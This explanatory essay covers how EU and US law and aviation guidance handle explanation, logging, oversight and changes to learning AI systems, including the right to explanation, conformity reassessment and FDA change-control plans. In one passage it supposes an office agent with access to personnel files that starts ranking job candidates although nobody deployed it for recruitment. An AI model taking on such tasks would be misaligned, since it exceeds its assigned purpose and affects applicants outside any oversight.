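The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to log. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment included a break-in from January, and a company that deleted its logs after six months might have had nothing left to examine.

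Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system cannot explain itself could presumably comply by describing the system's accuracy and limitations. A stricter rule might lead providers to produce many explanations that are easy to read but false.

Oversight is the hardest of the three duties to prove. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but people can know about this bias and still give in to it. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight, and asks for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Such evidence would show that somebody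 had the authority to stop an autonomous ferry, but not that they would recognise when to stop it.

### Who can demand an explanation

*Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

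These conditions leave out most of the autonomous systems that people meet in physical form:

| Who asks | Right under Article 86? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant whom a recruitment system ranked too low for an interview | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| A driver held at a red light by AI traffic control | No | Point 2 covers road traffic |
| A pedestrian hit by a driverless car | No | Vehicles come under Annex I |
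| A worker injured by a factory robot | No | Machinery comes under Annex I |
| A ferry passenger who wonders why it turned | No | Annex III does not list passenger transport |
| A customer whose flight an AI agent cancelled | No | Annex III does not list travel booking |

Some robots are not high-risk. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but AI in robots that patrol heating plants is not, because these robots can only detect problems, not act on them. The Act's main duties might not apply to the robot in the nuclear waste store for the same reason. The examples accompany draft guidelines that the Commission consulted on until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

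The wording of Article 86 also fits advisory systems better than systems that act on their own. It describes an organisation looking at a system's output and then deciding something about a person, but when an autonomous car brakes, nobody at the company makes such a decision.

The starting date for the right to an explanation is unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone this article. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems before December 2027.

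The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

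The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

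The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. A company could show compliance by changing the customer's data in an archived copy of the scoring model and recording which changes alter the result. Current methods can do this well for a model with a few dozen inputs. If the model has learned from new cases since the refusal and nobody saved the old version, the company can only guess which data led to the refusal.

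The GDPR right covers personal data in any sector but usually applies only to fully automated decisions. Article 86 also applies when a person decides with a system's help, but not where other EU law already provides the same right. Its practical effect is therefore likely to be limited, according to an opinion published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. Article 86 could still help job applicants when a manager makes the final choice, because employers might otherwise avoid explaining a ranking by having somebody approve it.

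### When a change makes a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show in a *conformity assessment* that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But for systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

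A lender could use this exception to keep its explanations valid for longer. Suppose it documented that its decision boundary would turn by at most five degrees before a new assessment. The earlier advice to raise an income score to 0.55 would then remain correct until that assessment, because it fails only after the boundary turns about 9.5 degrees. But the Act does not require providers to set limits in terms of explanations. A lender could instead promise a minimum accuracy, and the reasons for its decisions could change completely while it kept that promise.

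Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows that a substantial modification can be hard to recognise. An employer might retrain a recruitment system on the last twelve months of applications, change its scoring weights, or use it for more kinds of jobs. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. Each change could affect who gets an interview, and whether it counts as substantial depends partly on whether the provider anticipated it in the first assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, they also carry out the assessment themselves.

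Schnurr gives a more worrying example, in which a hospital uses three connected systems. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. A second uses the estimate when advising on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The first provider then releases an improved version under a plan it documented in advance. If the update moves a patient from high risk to low, the third system will raise alarms later for that patient, although nobody has changed it. "No alarm, because all readings are within this patient's limits" would be a true explanation, but it would not help a nurse find the update. The hospital cannot find this problem by assessing each system separately, so it would have to test the whole chain after every update.

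Schnurr notes that a general-purpose system usually has no assessed purpose to compare a change with, and that the Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. For example, an office agent with access to personnel files might start ranking candidates even though nobody deployed it for recruitment.

The Omnibus may also discourage improvements. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin can mostly stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company with an old, poorly documented system could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving its design alone. The amended article does not specify whether learning in use counts as a design change.

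### Medical devices with approved changes

US law lets a regulator approve changes in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, published in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

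- a description of each planned change, including whether people or software will make it and whether it will affect all devices or only some
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

When the FDA first proposed the idea in 2019, it gave the example of intensive care software that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. A new version that does this could go into use without another review. A version marketed as predicting instability 15 minutes ahead would need one, because the plan did not include prediction.

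The statute allows the FDA to require labelling that users need as the device changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan. The guidance recommends telling users from the start that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, because updates may change how the device performs, what inputs it needs or how to use it. It also recommends that the manufacturer update the labelling after a change to summarise what changed and how the device now performs. The guidance is not binding, and a plan does not have to require the device to explain individual results.

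The main evidence is a performance test on data that the developers did not use for training. Current test methods work well when a manufacturer retrains a model and releases it as a new version. Testing is harder for software that changes after every patient, because doctors may not know for weeks whether its last output was correct.

Even a good test may not give users the information they need. An update can introduce new kinds of errors, like those that misled the workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and nurses would not learn of them from the labelling if the overall detection rate had stayed the same. A list of the kinds of patients whose results had changed would help more, and a manufacturer could produce one by running the old and new versions on the same records.

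The EU has no equally clear route for medical devices that keep learning. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the AI Act and the EU's medical device law together apply to them.

### Aviation's objectives for explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing what explanations should do. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The objectives depend on who receives the explanation:

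| Recipient | What EASA wants them to have | Evidence of compliance | Can current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and air traffic controllers | Explanations they can use to judge an output, in time to act, with an indication of how reliable the output is | Crews in a simulator accept good outputs and reject planted bad ones | Such trials are possible, but each covers one display and one kind of task |
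| Developers and certification staff | Information about the model that supports its development and approval | An explanation method finds faults that testers have hidden in a model | Only partly, since methods such as heat maps can miss what drives a decision |
| Safety investigators | Recorded data that explains the system's behaviour afterwards | A separate team works out the cause of a staged incident | Largely, if the model has not changed and the records include its inputs |

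The objectives for pilots and controllers are close to what research on timing would recommend. Applicants should decide which outputs need an explanation, match its detail to the task and the user's expertise, and let users ask for more. They should also ensure that the explanation is valid, which is the hardest part to show for a neural network. Developers can check whether a warning such as "runway blocked" matches the camera image, but showing that the obstacle caused the warning is much harder.

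The concept paper excludes learning in operation and reinforcement learning. It covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. Under this guidance, an aircraft could collect data in flight for a later version, which would need approval as a change, but it could not adjust its own model between flights.

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal based on this work, and invited comments until February 2026. The AI Act barely applies to aircraft. Instead, the Omnibus amends seven articles of EU aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. This leaves EASA and the Commission some freedom to adapt the requirements on logging and oversight to aviation.

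### Should testing come before explanation?

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that regulators should not value explanation above accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because they helped patients, but convincing medical theories have often been wrong. If regulators insisted on explanations, hospitals might choose a less accurate system, which would harm patients. London would restrict each system to tasks for which tests have shown it to be reliable.

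The FDA's plans mostly follow this approach, and the small average benefit that Haag found from explanations supports it. Some engineers also put safety before explanation. The SafeTRANS *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), written by German companies and researchers, treats explainability as an addition to a system that is already safe.

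One reply, made by the consumer organisation BEUC in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), is that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons for them. A credit model that is right about 98% of 50,000 applicants is wrong about 1,000, and the accuracy figure doesn't help any of those 1,000 show that their own result was a mistake. London was writing about medicine, where doctor and patient both want an accurate diagnosis, but a lender may lose little by refusing a few reliable customers. BEUC's argument seems right, and better testing would not remove the need for explanations. But it only supports explanations that help with a challenge, such as which data the lender used and what would have changed the result, and not an account of the network's inner workings.

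Rare failures are a problem for testing itself. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trip, the chance of *n* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, one needs about

*n* = 3/*p*

trips without a single failure. For a ferry that may have at most one serious failure in 100,000 crossings, that means 300,000 crossings, or 41 years at 20 crossings a day. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show that they were about as safe as human drivers in this respect.

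Simulators let developers test faster, but only in situations somebody thought to simulate. Understanding how a system works can reveal a fault before it causes an accident. An engineer who read the rule that made Uber's test car discard an object's earlier positions could have seen the danger without any road testing. But that was a written rule, and explanations of neural networks are much less dependable. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a trade-off between systems based on explicit symbols and rules, which are often easier to verify, and learned systems, which usually cope better with larger problems.

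The comparison with drugs is weaker for systems that change. Aspirin is the same substance every year, so old trials remain useful, but a test of an adaptive system describes only the version tested. London could answer that regulators should require new tests after each change. This works for occasional updates, but not for a ferry that changes its steering after every crossing. Explanations do not solve this problem either, because they also become outdated when the system changes.

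Slowing the changes down is probably the most practical answer. The ferry could collect data on every crossing but receive a new policy only once a month, after the developers had tested it in a simulator, compared it with the old one and archived both. The ferry would then adapt more slowly to new conditions, such as the arrival of kayaks in summer, so the operator might have to set a wider passing distance by hand until the next release.
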